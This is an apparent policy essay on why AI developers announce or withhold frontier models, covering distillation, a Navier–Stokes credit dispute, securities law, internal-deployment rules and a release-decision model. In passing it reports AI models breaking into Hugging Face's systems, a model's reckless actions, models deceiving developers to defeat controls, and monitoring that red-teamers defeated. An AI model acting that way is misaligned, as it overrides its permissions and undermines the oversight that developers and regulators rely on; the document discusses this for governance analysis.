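These dates show when each kind of model appeared, not when it equalled o1. The clearest match was R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported that R1 scored 79.8% on a 2024 American mathematics contest, against 79.2% for the full o1.

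In September OpenAI had revealed that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error with rewards, could teach a model to reason this way, and that scores kept rising with more training and more time to reason. Rivals therefore knew that the approach was worth a large investment. OpenAI kept the training recipe secret and showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning, giving competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

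We can't tell from the dates how much the announcement helped rivals. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it later used for R1. In August, Google researchers published work on giving models more time to think. Both companies might have developed reasoning models without OpenAI, though probably later. Their records of how many people and chips they moved to this work after 12 September would be better evidence.

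### What rivals can take from a released model

Because o1-preview was on sale, rivals could also study its answers. Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, can be very cheap. In early 2025, researchers from Stanford and elsewhere made s1 by training Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked answers, with the reasoning taken from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The final training run took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and s1 beat o1-preview on some contest mathematics. The Qwen model was already capable, so the training taught it to use knowledge it mostly already had.

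OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later denied training R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI, but said the web pages used to train the underlying model might have contained text generated by OpenAI's systems.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would be easy to mistake for ordinary heavy use. Anthropic also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

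A developer can avoid this by announcing a model without releasing it. Rivals learn from the announcement that a result is possible, but they cannot query the model. Limited access carries an intermediate risk, since a few vetted partners are easier to monitor than millions of customers. A developer that publishes a model's proofs gives rivals some outputs they could train on, but not the failed attempts and private reasoning behind the proofs, or answers to the rivals' own questions.

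Preventing distillation is a plausible reason for withholding a model, but little evidence suggests it has been the main reason for any large developer. A developer can protect some of a model's value while still selling access to it by hiding its reasoning and closing suspicious accounts. Withholding the model protects more of that value, but only until rivals find the same methods themselves.

### Mark Chen's answer to Gemini 3

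In late 2025, OpenAI answered Google with a claim about unreleased models. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, and reviewers widely judged it better than OpenAI's best model. About two weeks later, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on Ashlee Vance's podcast, *Core Memory*, that OpenAI already had internal models that performed at Gemini 3's level. He said OpenAI would release them soon, followed by even better ones.

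Listeners couldn't check Chen's claim on the day he made it, but they could soon afterwards, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. By the companies' own figures, GPT-5.2 scored 92.4% on a test of graduate-level science and 34.5% on Humanity's Last Exam, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% and 37.5%. Chen's claim was therefore about right if GPT-5.2 was one of the models he meant.

OpenAI was also working faster. At the start of December its chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to put other projects aside and improve ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3, but OpenAI must have started it before Google's launch, because developers take months to build such a model. OpenAI said that the model had been in progress for a long time and that the code red was not why it came out that week. Gemini 3 may still have affected the release date or the final tuning.

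### The dispute over the fluid equations

There is much better evidence that a rival's work prompted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, because OpenAI admitted it. The rival's result was still secret at the time. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked for about a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, Buckmaster called it a purely personal collaboration and paid for the computing himself. The two used Claude and OpenAI's Codex. By 15 August 2026 they had shown that such a fluid can break down under a smooth outside force, and a week later they had verified the proof in Lean.

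OpenAI began its own effort on 1 September, after its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved famous problems. Altman said the rumour was about Anthropic's models. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he wrote, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

The rumour, which some people took to mean that Anthropic itself had solved Navier–Stokes, was wrong. Two individuals had solved a related, easier problem. OpenAI says it learned this only after finishing and verifying its own proof on 6 September, when it contacted the pair to propose a joint announcement recognising their priority. It had raced to match a result its rivals didn't have, and so went beyond them. As with the missiles, an exaggerated idea of a rival's progress made the other side work faster, but this time nobody had boasted. Few others could have spent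 millions of dollars on such a response.

Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI learned more than a rumour. He says he knew of nobody else pursuing a breakdown under an outside force, and he asked whether his private work in Codex had contributed. OpenAI says it did not access either man's user data. Willison quotes its denial that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work while solving the problem. But OpenAI told reporters it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the two men's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

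The similarity between the two approaches is weak evidence of copying. The official Navier–Stokes problem has versions that allow an outside force, and mathematicians generally regard the Euler equations as a step towards it. Quanta Magazine reported that both teams relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed an unusual strategy for such problems. Altman said that once OpenAI could see the pair's papers, the two approaches appeared to be different. OpenAI could help settle whether there was copying by publishing the instructions it gave its agents on 1 September and the sources the agents consulted.

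Buckmaster alleges that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, then pressed him to drop Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*, and said he had followed academic norms.

Buckmaster published on 8 September, about 12 hours before OpenAI. He apologised for the state of the papers and said outside pressure had forced him to release them early. In Gill's model the leader decides whether to disclose, but Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had chosen secrecy, had to publish early once a rumour revealed their work.

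### Did the later claims answer one another?

Both companies made more mathematical claims that autumn. OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts on 6 October, including the result on the Riemann zeta function. In November Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. On 20 November Alpöge posted his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the same zeta function.

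The dates don't establish that Alpöge's proof was a response to OpenAI's zeta result, though it looks like one. He worked on the proof with Claude for six weeks. If those weeks ended on 15 November, when he says the proof came together, he started around 4 October, two days before OpenAI published its result. If they ended on the day he posted the proof, he started around 9 October, three days after OpenAI published. He also had a reason unrelated to OpenAI to choose the problem, since he had helped examine Anthropic's earlier result about the function.

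The two companies could also have produced similar results in the same months without reacting to each other. Their models had become good enough at about the same time, and both had the same short list of famous problems to try. It is easier to tell whether a developer was responding to a rival when it says what it had heard and when it started work. OpenAI gave both facts about Navier–Stokes, but neither company has given them for the later claims.

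## What must developers disclose about models they keep back?

A developer in the United States or the European Union can usually keep a strong model secret from the public. If it talks about the model, it must not mislead investors or customers, but it can meet this duty by saying nothing. A large enough developer must also report some of the risks of using the model internally, though confidential reports to officials mostly satisfy this requirement. The public may therefore learn very little from either duty.

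### When does a claim mislead investors?

The main American rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, prohibits false statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. It also prohibits half-truths, which mislead by leaving out something important. The rule applies to private companies that sell shares, such as OpenAI, as well as to listed ones.

In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important. In 1988 it said that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both the event's probability and its size. Suppose an unreleased model has a 10% chance of adding $100 billion to a developer's value. That chance is worth $10 billion, which is 0.6% of Anthropic's $1.6 trillion valuation but nearly a third of the $32 billion at which investors valued Safe Superintelligence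 in 2025. Courts don't use a fixed percentage, but a lie about the model would almost certainly be material at Safe Superintelligence, while lawyers could argue about whether it was material at Anthropic.

The Court also held in 1988 that a company's silence is misleading only if it has a duty to speak. But a developer that publishes a score may have to explain it. Meta's leaderboard result for a version of Llama 4 that it never released looks like a half-truth. An investor suing over it would still have to prove that Meta acted knowingly or recklessly and that the claim caused a loss. An honest mistake, such as an employee wrongly announcing that a model had solved ten open problems, is not fraud.

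### Forecasts and share offerings

Since 1995, American law has protected companies from private lawsuits over many forward-looking statements if they label the statements as forecasts and add meaningful warnings. This protection could cover "We expect to release this model in the spring", but not a benchmark score, because a score reports a past result.

The protection does not cover initial public offerings or companies that don't yet report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. Private developers therefore make their predictions without it, though courts may still take their warnings into account. The protection also doesn't stop the SEC from bringing a case.

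On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic might not be able to claim the 1995 protection for forward-looking statements, because he made the promise so close to its offering. But Amodei gave no dates or tests that would show whether the company had kept the promise, and courts often treat statements this general as too vague to be material.

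Investors who sue over a material error in the document that opens a share offering don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Companies therefore fill these documents with warnings. Anthropic's contained more than 90 pages of them, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, called Anthropic's warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" unusual, according to Asianet Newsable's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Says SEC Staff Is Reviewing Anthropic’s ‘Unusual’ AI*.

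SEC staff read prospectuses before an offering and may ask a company to substantiate its business claims, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). A claim in a prospectus has therefore faced more outside scrutiny than one in a blog post, although the staff don't run the company's models.

### Publicity before an offering

American law also restricts what a company can say while it prepares to sell shares. Before publicly filing for an offering, the company generally may not promote the shares, and regulators can treat even publicity that only stirs up investor interest as promotion. After filing, executives can pitch the shares in person, but most written offers must be made in a prospectus.

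Anthropic (2026) followed these limits when it announced its filing on 26 October. The announcement contained the type of share, the exchange, the ticker symbol and a long legal notice, but nothing about what Claude could do. Companies must also make their filing public at least 15 days before they start pitching to investors, according to International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* Anthropic set its price range exactly 15 days after filing.

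A company can keep advertising its products during this time, as long as it publishes the kind of factual information it normally gives customers. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June, eight days before it released Fable 5, and it released several more models before the shares went on sale. An announcement about a model that nobody can buy is less clearly covered by this exception, because customers have no use for the information yet. Anthropic could still point out that it regularly publishes research.

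In 2004 Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's share offering. Google then added the interview to its prospectus and warned that it might have broken the publicity rules.

The restrictions apply to the company and its banks, not to reporters. Anthropic told some of its banks to limit their deal teams to four people, probably because it feared leaks, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). Reuters had already published details from a draft of the filing. Companies usually stay cautious for the first 25 days of trading, when dealers must still give buyers a prospectus. The Riemann claim appeared early in that period.

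### What changes after a company lists its shares?

A listed company has to publish quarterly and annual reports and announce certain events within four business days. Training a strong model is not one of those events. Nasdaq also normally requires companies to disclose material news promptly, but a company can judge that an unfinished or untested model is not yet material.

Private demonstrations are riskier for a developer once its shares are publicly traded. Under Regulation FD, a listed company that tells a fund manager something material must also tell the public, unless the manager agrees to keep it confidential. A manager who agrees generally can't trade on the information. A listed developer can still show investors an unreleased model, but not simply to persuade them to buy more of its shares on the stock market right away.

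Anthropic's partners Amazon and Google had early access to Mythos Preview and are also Anthropic shareholders. Each held a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If they learn something material about a future model through early access, insider-trading law restricts what they can do with their shares. The same law applies to a developer's researchers, who use its strongest models before anyone else.

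### Penalties for false AI claims

American authorities have punished companies for exaggerating their use of AI. In March 2024 the SEC fined Delphia, an investment adviser, $225,000 for saying that it used AI to analyse its clients' data and choose investments when it had not built such a system.

In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with two counts of fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. He had raised more than $40 million after telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Nate was a private company, so developers can face such charges even if their shares aren't publicly traded.

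Consumer law can apply too. Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the Federal Trade Commission said in 2025 that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general text. The company paid no fine, but it had to stop making unsupported claims, keep evidence for any future claims and notify its customers.

All three companies made claims about services that customers were already using. No regulator appears to have penalised a leading AI developer for overstating the ability of an unreleased model. Regulators could do so, because they can demand internal records even if the model never goes on sale. But they need a reason to investigate, and the SEC encourages insiders to provide one by paying them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases.

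### IBM, Microsoft and the argument from reputation

A false claim can also break competition law if a dominant firm uses it to keep customers away from rivals. IBM announced its System/360 family of computers in April 1964, before it could deliver any. Later that year it announced a very fast model aimed at the same customers as Control Data's 6600, but did not deliver one until 1967. Control Data sued in 1968, complaining of "paper machines and phantom computers". IBM settled in 1973 and sold Control Data one of its subsidiaries as part of the deal.

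The US government included early product announcements in its 1969 case against IBM, but dropped the case in 1982. In *United States v. Microsoft*, Judge Stanley Sporkin refused in 1995 to approve a settlement about software licensing, partly because it did not address such announcements. He pointed to internal documents suggesting that Microsoft had announced products early to hold back rivals' sales. An appeals court overruled him because the government had not accused Microsoft of this in its complaint. The appeals court did not decide whether the announcements were illegal.

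Competition law doesn't force firms to announce products either. A federal appeals court ruled in 1979 that Kodak had no duty to warn a smaller rival about a new camera and film before launching them.

Franklin Fisher and IBM's other defenders thought fear of a ruined reputation made court action largely unnecessary. Court action might also frighten honest firms into silence, depriving buyers of useful information. The legal scholar Robert Prentice replied in 1996 that reputation was not enough of a safeguard and that the law should hold dominant firms liable for vaporware. Customers with few alternatives may have to stay with a firm even after it lies to them.

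Reputation is an even weaker safeguard when a model never goes on sale. A competition case would also be harder to win today, because no AI developer dominates its market as IBM did and announcing a model does little to reduce rivals' sales.

### What the laws require for internal models

Three laws deal with the risks of models that a developer uses internally. This is how they stand in December 2026.

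| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Models used only internally | Covered | Covered | Disputed |
| Regular reporting | Confidential summary of internal risks, normally every three months | The same | Detailed report when a model goes on the market |
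| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger. Their main reporting duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that an internal model will get around human oversight. They must also review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company.

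SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The ban could apply to a developer that exaggerated a model's danger to get attention, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-2. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a cautious warning that later proved wrong would probably be legal. The ban doesn't cover false claims about a model's mathematical ability.

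SB 53 doesn't require developers to report every alarming incident. Its definition of a reportable incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, so any duty to report the break-in would have depended on the deception provision.

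### Does the EU law apply?

The EU AI Act covers an AI system once someone puts it into service, which includes a developer's "own use". But it covers a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, only when the developer places the model on the market. A developer could therefore argue that a model it uses only internally is exempt.

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* gives two replies. The weaker one is that "placing on the market" includes making a model available to the developer's own business, a reading that would remove most of the difference between the two phrases. The stronger one relies on Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory introduction, which treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model used in a company's coding agent would then be covered, even if only staff could use the agent.

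Recital 97 also supports the other side, because it exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that only proves theorems might qualify, but one that writes the code for the next Claude probably wouldn't, because Anthropic sells Claude. The Act separately excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Its recitals are not binding, and only a court can settle the question.

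Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice accept more detailed duties, including protection against sabotage by their own models. But they have to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For an internal model, officials may see only the company's general safety policy and reports of serious incidents.

### Three gaps in the rules

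Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper describe three weaknesses in these laws in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. One is that their scope is unclear. Neither California's law nor New York's defines "extensive" internal use, so a company could treat months of daily work by a model as continued testing. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a more obvious gap. It would ban developers from deploying models that break its rules, but a model used only inside the company would not count as deployed.

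Another weakness is that an internal model can change faster than its developer reports on it. A company might assess a model in January, then train it further and connect it to new tools every day in February. By March the model could be far more capable, even if no single change met the company's own criteria for a new disclosure.

Quarterly reports can miss a model's whole period of secret use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it. If a company reports every 91 days and a model's internal use is equally likely to begin on any day of that cycle, there is a 46% chance that a report falls due within the first 42 days. Internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average in early 2026, according to a METR report cited in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. Over two months, the chance rises to about 67%.

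The third weakness is that regulators often don't know what to ask for. New York requires large developers to register, so officials will know which companies to watch, but not which models those companies are running. Both states receive summaries instead of test data and cannot independently check them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection, although staff may be the only people who know that a report is wrong.

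### What announcements leave out

Two proposals from 2026 suggest what developers should report. Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of questions about internal models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) provides a template meant to satisfy all three laws. The table compares the information they request with what a reader can learn from a benchmark score or a proof.

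| Subject | Score or proof | 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Results the developer chose to publish | How far the model surpasses public ones in areas such as hacking |
| Failures | Little or nothing | Tests of whether it misbehaves or cheats at tasks |
| Safeguards | Nothing | How staff monitor it, and whether testers could defeat the monitoring |
| Internal use | Nothing | Its tasks, how long it works alone and how much of its work people check |
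| Incidents | Nothing | Unauthorised actions, including minor ones |

Companies answer some of these questions in system cards. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, for example, described the model's reckless actions. But companies usually publish a card when they announce or release a model, which may be weeks after they began using it internally.

Charnock and colleagues would start with four disclosures: the bad behaviour a developer watches for and how it would respond, the model's lead over public ones, its safeguards, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. The last would be especially informative. Two companies might both say that AI writes most of their code, but the risk is very different if experts check nearly every change at one and hardly any at the other.

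Delaney and colleagues want developers to argue that an internal model is safe by addressing whether it could cause harm, whether it is inclined to, and whether it would have the opportunity. Developers would have to give the strongest objections to their own conclusions and explain any missing evidence. Developers would update the argument within 14 days if a stronger model or a serious incident undermined it, and report every three months otherwise. This would close much of the timing gap, though the developer would still decide whether its earlier argument had failed.

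### The case against fuller disclosure

Security is a good reason to withhold some details. An attacker or a dishonest employee who knows exactly how a company monitors its models can look for ways around the monitoring. Delaney and colleagues add that a misbehaving model might read the reports too. They would put information about insider threats in a confidential annex for regulators. Outsiders can also find weaknesses without publishing them. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

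Companies also have trade secrets to protect. A report could reveal to rivals that a company had a large training run under way, or where in its research it was using AI. If a developer revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel forced to do the same. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing rounded figures, delaying some information and giving the rest to regulators or outside evaluators.

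These objections are much stronger for some questions than for others. A competitor gains little from knowing that a model exceeded its permissions twice last quarter. A developer that has just advertised a major proof has already told its rivals what is possible, so it can't easily argue that describing its safety reviews in general terms would reveal too much.

Embarrassment is harder to deal with. If companies have to publish every problem they find, they may look less carefully. Confidential reports reduce that danger, but the public then has to trust regulators who can't check the reports. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written report can be used against them later. That depends on whether someone discovers the truth and how large the penalty is. California's maximum fine for one violation equals about eight minutes of sales at Anthropic's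 third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. The EU's limit is 3% of revenue, which would be about $1 billion for Anthropic on just the first nine months of 2026, but the EU law, unlike California's, may not cover internal models.

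## Do announcements weaken the pressure to release?

An announcement can make a developer more willing to withhold a model, but only if the developer already has a lot to gain by keeping the model to itself. If it would lose more by not selling the model than it would gain from exclusive use, it should sell, however much praise the announcement brings. An announcement can also increase the pressure to release, because people who hear about a strong model want to use it.

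### Why keep a strong model internal?

In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Stix and colleagues argued that developers might soon earn more by using their best models themselves than by selling access to them. The most valuable use would be AI research. People who can build leading models are scarce and expensive, so a model that could do their work might give a company that now has hundreds of researchers the equivalent of tens of millions. The company could then build a better model sooner and use that one to build the next.

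If the first company to build human-level AI will gain a lead that nobody can close, a developer would be unwise to rent out a model that speeds up its rivals' research. Delaney and colleagues also expect this worry to make companies more reluctant to release such models. A developer can refuse to serve a known rival, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, but it can't easily spot one that signs up under another name.

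Stix and colleagues support the idea of a winner-takes-all race with a passage from the *International AI Safety Report* about the economics of selling a model. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $40 million, but answering a question with it costs only a few cents, so a leading developer can serve a huge market cheaply. That gives the developer a reason to sell its model widely. A lead in research might also be decisive, but the low cost of answering questions does not show this.

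Computing capacity is also scarce, and chips being used to serve customers can't run experiments. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes a research run at Anthropic in which an unreleased model produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. At $40 per million output tokens, the API price of Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, those tokens would sell for about $1,240. But a subscriber who uses a $200 monthly plan to its limit gets about 3 million tokens in 36 hours, so the run used about as many tokens as ten such subscribers, who together pay about $100 for that period. A research run is much easier to justify if it displaces $100 of subscriptions rather than $1,240 of API sales. These are list prices, and only Anthropic knows what the unreleased model costs to run.

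A developer that is short of chips could also raise the price instead of withholding the model.

Competition also gives companies a reason to stay silent about their best systems. Stix and colleagues expect companies in a close race to stop sharing information about these systems as well as access to them. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly advertised theirs.

So far, it is unclear whether developers are keeping models internal for longer. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the wait had shortened by GPT-5. Outside testers had that model for three weeks before release, though OpenAI's staff may have had it longer. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 15 weeks before the public could buy a model of its class.

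### What 25 researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI developers, nine were at universities, and five were at other companies or non-profits. The interviewers asked them to imagine AI systems that could significantly speed up AI research, and to say whether companies would release these systems or keep them internal.

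Of the twenty people who addressed the question clearly, ten expected companies to keep the systems internal, four expected public release, and six gave more qualified answers. Three of those six thought it would depend on the company. The table shows how many interviews included each reason. One person could give several reasons, including some on each side, so the counts don't show how many people held each view.

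| Reason to withhold | Interviews | Reason to release | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive advantage | 12 | Financial pressure | 10 |
| Limited computing capacity | 10 | Government intervention | 7 |
| Security and the spread of abilities | 6 | Business model and culture | 6 |
| | | Value of specialised outside uses | 4 |
| | | Secrets would get out anyway | 3 |

A former researcher at a leading developer said that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries. A developer that got this return on every chip would hardly sell anything. But the return probably falls as a company runs more experiments, because people still have to choose them and interpret the results. It would then make sense to split the chips between research and customers.

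A researcher at a leading developer argued that AI companies know little about other fields and so have "vast incentives" to sell to people who do. A start-up founder thought people overestimated the chance that developers would keep models secret. "Holding a model back is expensive," the founder said, because developers have to raise billions of dollars a year and show investors growing revenue. If investors want growing revenue, announcing a model without selling it would do little to satisfy them.

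Some participants said that leaks and a culture of boasting would help AI abilities spread beyond the companies. But the standard questions did not cover announcements, so the interviews can't show whether boasting about a model usually leads to its release or replaces it.

These 25 people do not represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 14% took part. They found candidates through papers on self-improving AI, workshops and personal recommendations, so participants had probably thought about the subject more than most of their colleagues. Even with a random sample of 20, the true share expecting internal use could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. One author identified the reasons, and Claude sorted the answers about release into categories. Nobody measured how often a second person would have made the same choices.

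Field and colleagues give a different figure in the abstract, where they say that 17 of the 25 expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be "increasingly reserved" for internal use at companies or governments. This claim is broader because it includes governments, and because someone can expect more internal use and still think that companies will sell most of their models. On the narrower question, ten expected internal use and six gave qualified answers, for a total of 16. If both counts are right, at least one of the 17 either expected public release or gave no clear answer to that question. Field and colleagues don't explain the difference. The narrower count is the better guide to whether companies will release models, because it comes from a direct question about that choice.

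OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates "high" for AI self-improvement. The release is evidence against the view that companies will withhold any model that helps with AI research. People who expected companies to keep such models for internal use may have had a much stronger model in mind.

### A rule for deciding

Whether an announcement changes the decision depends on four quantities:

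- *I* is the gain from keeping the model internal. It includes only what the developer would lose by releasing the model, such as computing capacity and a lead over rivals, because staff can use a released model too.
- *R* is the profit the developer loses by not selling the model.
- *N* is the value of the investor confidence, recruits and reputation that release would bring.
- *s* is the share of *N* that an announcement supplies without release, from 0 to 1.

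A developer that releases the model gets *R* + *N*. One that announces the model and withholds it gets *I* + *sN*. Withholding is therefore better if

*I* > *R* + (1 − *s*)*N*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *I* is $12 billion, *R* is $10 billion and *N* is $8 billion. A developer that says nothing compares $12 billion with $18 billion and releases the model. If an announcement supplies half of *N* (*s* = 0.5), the developer compares $12 billion with $14 billion and still releases it. Withholding is better only when *s* is above 0.75.

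With the same *R* and *N*, the announcement matters only for a middle range of *I*.

| Gain from keeping the model internal | Decision |
|---|---|
| Below $10 billion | Release, even if an announcement supplies all of *N* |
| $10 billion to $18 billion | Depends on how much of *N* the announcement supplies |
| Above $18 billion | Withhold, even without an announcement |

Outsiders don't know a developer's real numbers and can easily misjudge *R* even from published accounts. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of about $17 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Mowshowitz, which implies a profit of about $1.9 billion. If it had stopped selling every model, it would have lost far more than that, because many of its costs would have continued. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that much of its infrastructure spending is fixed while its revenue depends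 on how much customers use its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But Anthropic could have used the idle chips for research, which would have raised *I*.

Withholding one new model costs a developer much less than that if its older models keep selling, as OpenAI's did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The developer loses only the extra profit the new model would have brought.

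### Selling a weaker version

Developers can also keep their strongest model to themselves and sell a slightly weaker one. One PhD student interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies to do this by distilling their best models into cheaper ones.

Suppose the weaker version would earn $7 billion of the $10 billion. The developer then loses only $3 billion by withholding its best model. If *I* and *N* are unchanged, it withholds that model even without an announcement, because $12 billion is more than $3 billion plus $8 billion.

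That exaggerates the advantage, because the weaker version also uses chips and helps rivals. If this reduces *I* to $7 billion, the developer needs an announcement that supplies more than half of *N*, which is still less than the three-quarters it needed when it had nothing else to sell. An announcement is therefore more likely to persuade a developer to withhold its best model than to leave the market.

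Selling the weaker version also makes the developer's claims about the stronger one more credible, which raises *s*. Announcements can therefore help a developer withhold one model partly because the developer has released others.

### When the benefits depend on future sales

The rule treats *N* as separate from sales, but investors may welcome a model only because they expect to profit when it goes on sale. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* observed that the value of AI companies depends on their technology continuing to spread.

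Suppose $5 billion of the $8 billion in the example depends on investors expecting the model to go on sale. If the developer announces that it will never sell the model, the announcement can supply at most $3 billion of *N*, so *s* is at most 0.375. This is below 0.75, so the developer does better by releasing the model.

A vague promise to release the model later would bring in more, but not indefinitely. If the amounts in the example are gains per quarter, an announcement might supply 90% of *N* at first and lose a fifth of its remaining effect each quarter as people get impatient. After one quarter it would supply 72%, and release would be the better choice. The announcement would then have delayed release by a few months, but not replaced it.

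Recruitment depends less on sales than investment does, but a private demonstration can often do the work of an announcement there.

### How an announcement can increase the pressure

Customers can't ask for a model they haven't heard of. Once a developer announces one, customers may press for access, put off signing a long contract or tell their current supplier that something better is coming. If they do, the announcement has increased what the developer could earn by releasing the model, and so what it loses by waiting.

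Let *D* be this extra profit. An announcement can also reduce *I* if rivals learn from it that an approach works. Let *L* be that loss. After the announcement, withholding is better only if

*I* − *L* > *R* + *D* + (1 − *s*)*N*.

The announcement therefore weakens the pressure to release only when *sN* is greater than *D* + *L*. In the original example, an announcement that supplied 80% of *N* would be just enough to make the developer withhold the model, because $12 billion is more than $11.6 billion. Only $0.5 billion of extra demand would reverse that decision, even if rivals learned nothing.

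If an announcement prompts rivals to work faster, it can shorten the time for which withholding the model makes sense. Once a rival releases an equally strong model, the developer gains much less by keeping its own from the others, who can buy the released one instead. The developer may also start losing customers.

After their best-known announcements of 2026, Anthropic took about nine weeks to sell a Mythos-class model and OpenAI took about four to sell GPT-6 Astra. We would expect such short gaps if announcements created demand, but both companies may have planned to sell the models around then anyway. However, a month after announcing its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI had not released the model behind it. Demand for a model that proves theorems may be small, or OpenAI may have resisted it.

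The leak about Claude Mythos in March helps show whether publicity affects release plans, because Anthropic apparently didn't choose when the publicity began. Anthropic still launched the model much as it had planned in the leaked draft. The publicity doesn't seem to have hurried a general release or led Anthropic to restrict the model further. But Anthropic was already preparing to announce the model, so it would have expected attention when it made the plan.

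Early announcements are also unusual. If they brought large benefits at little cost, developers would presumably make them more often.

### Who can afford not to sell?

Several of the researchers interviewed in 2025 pointed out that a laboratory inside a large company may have more freedom to withhold a model. The parent company can pay for chips with income from its other businesses, so the laboratory doesn't need to impress new investors. The parent can also profit from a model without selling access to it. Meta, for example, used TestGen-LLM internally to write software tests for Instagram and Facebook.

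The next table applies the rule to three imaginary developers that would each gain $12 billion by keeping a model internal. The amounts are again illustrative.

| Developer | *R* | *N* | Share of *N* an announcement must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant on sales | $10 billion | $8 billion | More than 75% |
| Part of a large company | $10 billion | $3 billion | More than 33% |
| No product | $2 billion | $8 billion | None |

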